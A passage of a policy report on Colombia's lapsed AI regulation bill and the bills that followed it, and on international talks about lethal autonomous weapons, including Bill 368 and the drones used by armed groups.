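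The bill would also have protected a rejected family, since decisions made with the support of AI had to be comprehensible and open to review, and officials remained responsible for them. However, it did not expressly entitle the family to have a person decide the case again, and its article on impact assessments did not require the ministry to publish them. If the ministry ignored its duties, the case would have gone to the inspector general, as it does under the data protection law, and only a private supplier could have been fined.

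The bill would have improved the ministry's preparation more than the family's position. It would still have improved on the present rules, which set no general accuracy standard for such models, though the bill did not set a figure either.

### Urgency without a vote

The government asked for urgent treatment of the bill on 8 September 2025. An urgency message from the president gives a bill priority and requires the chamber considering it to decide within 30 days, but the bill does not pass automatically if Congress misses the deadline. The House committee did not appoint its rapporteur until 18 November.

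In December Senator Pedro Hernando Flórez and Representative Gerson Montaño recommended approval. Their report is easy to mistake for two rival ones, because the official journal printed it in two issues on 12 December, one dated the 4th and the other, Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley* (2025), the 3rd. Both have the same explanation and the same changes to the opening articles, and the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor treats them as a single joint report. The differences that matter are between the rapporteurs' text and the one the government filed:

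| | Filed in July 2025 | Rapporteurs' text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Test zones | High-risk systems may go through one | High-risk systems must go through one |
| AI research programmes | The government promotes them | The government may create them |
| Tax benefits for AI projects | Minciencias sets priorities among applicants | Deleted |
| Criminal law | The government proposes new offences within 12 months | Deleted |
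| Infringements | A breach that continues after a warning | Any breach of the listed duties, with warnings normally before penalties |

Several changes made spending commitments optional, in line with an opinion from the Finance Ministry. The change on test zones did the opposite, making their use mandatory, and looks like a mistake. Every bank, hospital and ministry with a high-risk system would have had to take it to a test zone, under rules from a committee that the government had two years to organise. The rapporteurs explained the change only with a brief note about changing the verb, and they left in place a sentence about avoiding categorical prohibitions.

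On 26 March 2026 the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor sent both Sixth Committees its article-by-article comments. The comments came from an online session held the previous October, before the rapporteurs' report existed, so they dealt mainly with the July text. The session began with 135 people connected and ended with 35, so its "consensus" means agreement within small working groups. Those groups included officials, companies, unions and academics, and they agreed most on governance. They did not want Minciencias to be the authority because it would have both promoted and policed AI, it lacked technical staff and a dedicated budget for the task, and each change of government could have disrupted its work. The cuts to the ministry's budget make the objection about staff and funding particularly convincing.

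The groups also asked for:

- a closed list of banned practices
- compulsory registration of software that uses AI, especially high-impact systems
- regular audits and public reports of incidents
- fines in proportion to a company's income
- a consumer's right to human review of significant automated decisions

They disagreed on whether companies should have to run a risk management system from the start. Individual members found more technical faults. Asobancaria pointed out that the bill punished the use of "unacceptable risk" systems but never created that category, and that its highest risk level was "critical". The rapporteurs had rewritten that article in December without correcting the error.

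According to Revista Raya, a working group of both houses met at least three times, and in December Senator Sonia Bernal, one of the bill's sponsors, spoke of consensus around it. But the bill lapsed on 19 June, one day before the legislative year ended, without a vote in either committee.

The elections probably did the most damage to the bill. Colombians chose a new Congress on 8 March, before the spring sittings began, and then voted for president in May and June. A long, disputed bill from an outgoing government was easy to leave aside, and the objections to its central authority can only have made this easier. Lack of time is a poor explanation, because the committees had the rapporteurs' report for six months. Hostile chairmen were not to blame either, since the presidents of both Sixth Committees had signed the bill as sponsors.

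### The case against the bill and the case for a law

The technology industry's association had asked Congress to shelve the bill, arguing that 91.8 per cent of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and that only 2.4 per cent of those use AI (Lozano, 2026, *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*). On this view, a country with so little adoption should not begin with compliance costs, because firms would have to pay for assessments before earning anything from the technology, and some would never try it. This worry had a domestic precedent in Colombia's compulsory anti-money-laundering systems, which participants in the Mesa considered effective but excessively complex.

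The figures are weaker evidence than the industry suggests. A bakery that does not use AI would have had no duties under the bill, and one that uses a chatbot to take orders would at most have had to tell its customers. The industry's argument is stronger for a small recruitment agency that ranks CVs with a product bought from a large supplier. The bill required the same yearly assessment of the agency as of a bank, although only the supplier knows how the product works. Juan David Gutiérrez, a professor at the Universidad de los Andes who helps run the Mesa, proposed letting the developer do the analysis if both sides agree, and delaying the high-risk duties for two years. These changes would have addressed much of the industry's concern while keeping the bill. The European Union has postponed its own high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028.

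The bill's supporters denied that they wanted to restrain innovation. The rapporteurs argued that the absence of clear rules puts fundamental rights at risk and leaves companies and researchers unsure what they may do. They said a law would give citizens confidence and investors legal certainty. MinCiencias added that a law could enable AI in health, farming, education and industry. The argument about rights is the better one, because legal certainty depends on precise rules and the bill left many of its definitions to later regulation.

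The journalist Camilo Andrés García told Revista Raya that the debate in Congress ignores how people in Colombia actually use AI. He had investigated a Facebook page with 1,146 AI-generated videos and 384.5 million views. Fifty of the videos mentioned President De la Espriella, all favourably, and featured invented reporters and witnesses. García did not identify who runs the page and found no link to the president's campaign or the government.

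This is a good reason to take AI seriously, but it does little to support Bill 043. The bill's main remedy for deepfakes was a label, and García found comments from people who believed these videos even though Facebook had labelled them as AI content. Law 2502 would not obviously help either, because it punishes impersonating a real person and these witnesses are invented.

### The bills filed since July 2026

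The new Congress first sat on 20 July 2026, and within three weeks its members had filed four bills devoted to AI:

- House Bill 025, by Aída Quilcué, Alfredo Mondragón and others, is a general law. Its statement of purpose repeats the opening of Bill 043 almost word for word, so it is very probably a revised version.
- Senate Bill 065, by John Amaya of the Green Alliance, would regulate AI from research to sale and supervision, on principles that include human dignity, human oversight and data protection.
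- Senate Bill 138, by Ana Paola Agudelo, Manuel Virguez and others, puts more weight on promoting AI. Its principles include shared responsibility and technological neutrality.
- Senate Bill 125, by Esteban Quintero and others, concerns AI and job security. It has the same title as the failed labour bill of 2023.

On 6 August the House bill was waiting for rapporteurs, and the Senate had not yet sent the other three to a committee, according to the Universidad Externado de Colombia. In early October Lozano described the House bill and Amaya's as still pending and complained that neither addresses who will lose their job to AI. That may be fair, but he overlooked Quintero's bill, which is about exactly this. All four need a favourable first debate by 20 June 2027, or they will lapse as Bill 043 did.

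Congress has also set up a cross-party commission on digital policy, led by Senator María Lucía Villalba and Representative Daniel Briceño, because the last Congress scattered its efforts over so many technology bills. The commission wants a single position on AI, with rules in proportion to risk and no automatic copying of foreign models. The sponsors of Bill 043 could have described their bill the same way, so the commission has yet to settle the disputed points, especially who should be the authority and which duties should be compulsory.

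It is less clear whether the new government wants an AI law. Members of Congress introduced all four bills before De la Espriella took office on 7 August, and his inaugural promises on AI teaching give little indication of his position. His support would matter, but a president can do little when the committees do not vote, as Petro's urgency message showed.

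## The autonomous weapons treaty and the armed drones of Colombia's conflict

While Congress failed to pass an AI law, Colombian diplomats pressed other governments for international rules on autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that because such weapons choose their own targets, their users will probably not know who or what the weapons will hit, or when and where.

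Drones flown by people are a more immediate problem for Colombia. FARC dissidents, armed groups that rejected or later abandoned the 2016 peace agreement, use them against soldiers and civilians. So does the National Liberation Army (ELN), a guerrilla group founded in the 1960s.

### Colombia's case for a treaty

In April 2015 Colombia called for multilateral regulation of autonomous weapons so that "no machine makes life or death decisions", according to Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), a survey of 97 countries. In 2017 Juan Manuel Santos, the president who signed the peace agreement with the FARC, endorsed a call by Nobel Peace laureates for a ban. In April 2018 Colombia asked for a new treaty to preserve meaningful human control, the standard that a person must understand, supervise and be able to stop a weapon's use of force.

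Most of the talks take place in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, but they decide by consensus, so a single government can block a treaty that all the others want.

At a conference in Costa Rica in February 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Belén Communiqué, which commits them to work together for the "urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations* notes that the communiqué also accepts work in forums other than the CCW. Moyes (2023), in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty*, counted 33 states that supported it. The region has 33 sovereign states, so Colombia was almost certainly one of the supporters. The communiqué is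 a political commitment with no timetable, and it is not legally binding.

Progress is easier in the UN General Assembly because it decides by vote. It adopted resolution 78/241 in 2023 by 152 votes to 4 and resolution 79/62 in 2024 by 166 to 3, according to Gutiérrez (2026) in *Décimotercera mesa de trabajo multiactor sobre regulación de inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, the record of a Bogotá seminar on autonomous weapons. Resolution 80/57, *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (UN General Assembly, 2025), followed on 1 December 2025. In it, the Assembly asked the CCW parties to finish drafting the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, but did not demand a treaty.

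Colombia was not among the 21 states that tabled the draft of the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), although governments can add their names later. The draft listed international criminal law among the rules that apply to autonomous weapons, but the final text left it out. Colombia had reason to regret the change, because international criminal law makes individual commanders answer for war crimes. Its ambassador to the UN had mentioned international criminal law in a speech to the UN Disarmament Commission in April 2025.

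*Intervención de la Embajadora Leonor Zalabata en el Debate General* (Zalabata, 2025) was more cautious than Colombia's 2018 position. In the speech, Zalabata supported meaningful human control throughout a weapon's life cycle and "international standards" for transparency, verification and oversight, but did not explicitly ask for a treaty. She also urged all states to do more to stop non-state actors from acquiring or misusing advanced technology. This was probably the speech's most practical request for Colombia, which is fighting several armed groups.

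In September 2025 Colombia went further and joined 38 other CCW parties in Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025). They said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of a draft by the chair of the CCW's expert group. The draft followed the "two-tier" approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the design and use of the rest.

Suppose an army releases drones over a rural district, programmed to attack anyone carrying a rifle. The software may mistake a farm tool for a rifle, or a hunter for a guerrilla, so this system would be a strong candidate for the ban. A gun on a warship that automatically shoots down incoming missiles poses less danger to civilians. Governments could allow it but limit where and for how long it operates, and require an officer who can switch it off.

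The 39 states used softer language than Colombia had used on its own. They referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and to negotiating "an instrument", without saying it had to be binding. The softer language probably helped persuade France and Germany, which both signed.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

By August 2026 more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, had said they were ready to negotiate, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). Those 66 are just over half of the parties, enough to win a majority vote but not to reach a decision under the CCW's consensus rule.

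The expert group finished its work on 4 September, having agreed on a description of autonomous weapons, a requirement of human judgement and control, measures to reduce risks, and provisions on responsibility. Agreement was easier because the group's mandate left open whether these elements would end up in a treaty or in voluntary guidelines. The following week, governments described the result very differently at a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Panama said the result lacked guidance on how to exercise human control in practice. Russia saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions and wanted each state to choose its own methods of control.

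The CCW parties then met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with these elements. Observers cited in ABC Color's *Casi un centenar de países muestran su apoyo a un tratado* (2026) said 98 countries spoke in favour of a treaty during the week. But Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules.

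The parties reached a compromise at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. They will "elaborate" an instrument, and government experts will report back in 2028. The conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expects the next two years to clarify which weapons the law of war forbids and which ones states can regulate, so a two-tier approach is still possible. But the decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, and governments could spend two years on a non-binding text.

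Supporters of a treaty could take it to the General Assembly or to an independent conference, as governments did with the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, and would then no longer need Russia's consent. South Africa, which also wants negotiations, warned in September that a second forum would deepen divisions. The countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay away, but a treaty without them could still be useful to Colombia if its neighbours joined.

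It is less clear whether Colombia still wants to lead on this. Petro's government made the country's 2025 statements, and De la Espriella had been in office only three months when the conference opened. The New Indian Express does not mention Colombia in its report on the outcome.

### Bill 368 of 2025

Colombia could also have banned autonomous weapons at home without waiting for the Geneva talks, as House Bill 368 of 2025 proposed. Gutiérrez described Colombia as the only Latin American country with a bill devoted to such weapons, although a general AI bill in Brazil also contains a ban. Representative Alejandro Toro of Petro's Pacto Histórico coalition, who co-authored the Colombian bill, presented it at the seminar in May 2026 with the slogan "prohibit the unacceptable and regulate the inevitable".

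The bill would have banned lethal autonomous weapons. Toro argued that Colombia already prohibits anti-personnel mines, which explode only when something physically sets them off, and so has even more reason to prohibit a system that can decide to kill. Semi-autonomous weapons would have remained legal under meaningful human control, especially when the system identifies a target and when someone decides to attack it. For example, an officer would have had to confirm that the figure on the screen is a combatant, and then separately decide to fire.

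The bill would also have amended Article 367 of the Penal Code, which punishes dealings in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, to criminalize manufacturing or deploying lethal autonomous weapons. This provision had the widest reach, because criminal law applies to company staff and guerrillas as well as soldiers.

Participants at the seminar found several weaknesses:

- The Defence Ministry would have written most of the detailed rules, although it is also a potential user of the weapons.
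- The bill paid too little attention to private companies, including security firms that supply their own systems.
- It used the concept of a "civil zone", which could conflict with the law of war and expose the bill to a constitutional challenge.
- An operator without proper training might simply approve whatever the system suggests, and then carry all the blame for a decision that he or she was never able to judge.

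The last of these is the most serious because it affects the weapons that the bill would have allowed. One working group proposed that the state buy only systems that a person can interrupt and switch off, and that the supplier be liable if these functions fail. Others wanted compulsory training in human rights and the law of war.

Students at the Universidad Javeriana wrote a broader draft of 48 articles for an academic competition. It was not before Congress. The draft covers all uses of AI in security and defence, from intelligence to migration control, and would require a human rights assessment before any deployment. It would also create a supervisory commission with members from outside the government, which would address the complaint about the Defence Ministry.

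The main objection was that Colombia could be at a strategic disadvantage if it renounced these weapons and others did not. Participants mentioned both a conflict with Peru and the armed groups. Toro replied that someone has to take the first step. He pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is imperfect but set a limit that states could not exceed.

His comparison is not very convincing, since that treaty binds most of the world and Bill 368 would have bound only Colombia. A better answer to that half of the objection is a regional agreement, which is realistic because Peru was one of the 39 states that asked for negotiations in September 2025. As for the armed groups, the bill would have let the army keep piloted drones, semi-autonomous weapons and everything else it uses now. The army would have lost only the option of letting a machine choose whom to kill, which is of doubtful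 value against guerrillas who live among civilians.

The objection is stronger for defence against drones, because an attack can be over in seconds and an automatic gun may react faster than a soldier. Such a gun can target drones rather than people, but falling debris or a missed shot can still kill someone. Whether the ban would have covered these guns depends on the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, which Toro acknowledged was one of the central difficulties. A good law would address them explicitly.

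Toro complained in May 2026 that the bill had gone a year without a debate. Like Bill 043, it needed a favourable committee vote by 20 June to survive, so it very probably lapsed as well.

CONPES 4144 requires the Defence Ministry to produce an AI strategy by 2026. The ministry could use the strategy to require human control over its own weapons without needing Congress. But the strategy could not create crimes or bind private companies, and a later minister could rewrite it.

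### What the rules mean for drones with pilots

A drone is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, though people often use the terms interchangeably. A drone may fly without help, holding its position in the wind or following a stored route, but if someone watches the camera picture, picks out a patrol and triggers the attack, that person has chosen the target and the weapon is not autonomous.

At the seminar, the Brazilian researcher Lutiana Valadares Fernandes Barbosa distinguished semi-autonomous weapons, which need a person's authorisation to attack, from supervised ones, which attack on their own while a person can intervene. Fully autonomous weapons have neither safeguard. The FARC dissidents and the ELN use piloted drones, which have less autonomy than any of these weapons, so even a strict treaty ratified by every government would not cover most of the present attacks.

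International law already covers these attacks. Article 3 common to the four Geneva Conventions binds every party to an internal armed conflict, including groups that never signed them. The customary law of war also obliges them to distinguish civilians from fighters, refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm, and take precautions to protect civilians. A guerrilla who drops explosives from a drone on a village market violates these rules just as he would by firing a mortar at it. Under Colombian law he also commits a crime if he attacks soldiers, because members of armed groups have no legal right to take part in the fighting. Colombia's difficulty is catching the pilots and their commanders, and new prohibitions would do little to solve it.

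A future CCW protocol could bind armed groups too. A 2001 amendment extended the CCW to internal conflicts in states that have accepted the amendment, and it obliges each party to such a conflict to follow the CCW's rules. New protocols can depart from this, so negotiators would have to keep the same scope in a protocol on autonomous weapons. Even then, a group that already attacks civilians is unlikely to respect a ban.

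A treaty could help more by limiting supply. If fewer states produced autonomous weapons, fewer weapons could be stolen or resold. The General Assembly named their spread to non-state actors as a concern in resolution 80/57. Limiting supply would work best for complete military systems and much less well for software. As one participant in Bogotá pointed out, inspectors can trace enriched uranium, but a hundred lines of code can be sent by email. The supply of civilian drones would also be hard to limit, because farmers and film crews have good reasons to buy them.

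The distinction between remotely piloted and autonomous drones may also become harder to maintain. Valadares cited a 2021 UN panel report that documented the use of a Turkish-made drone in autonomous mode in Libya, and she described the war in Ukraine as the main testing ground for autonomy. Armies often defend against drones by jamming the radio link to the pilot. Jamming would not stop a drone that no longer needs the link, so both the Colombian army and its opponents have a reason to want one.

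Autonomous weapons could make it harder for civilians to obtain justice. After an attack with a piloted drone, prosecutors can look for the person who flew it and the commander who gave the order. If software chose the target, responsibility could be spread among the commander, the operator, the programmer and the supplier, and each could blame the others. The meaningful human control that Colombia demands would help by keeping an identifiable person in charge of each attack, at least among forces that obey the rule.
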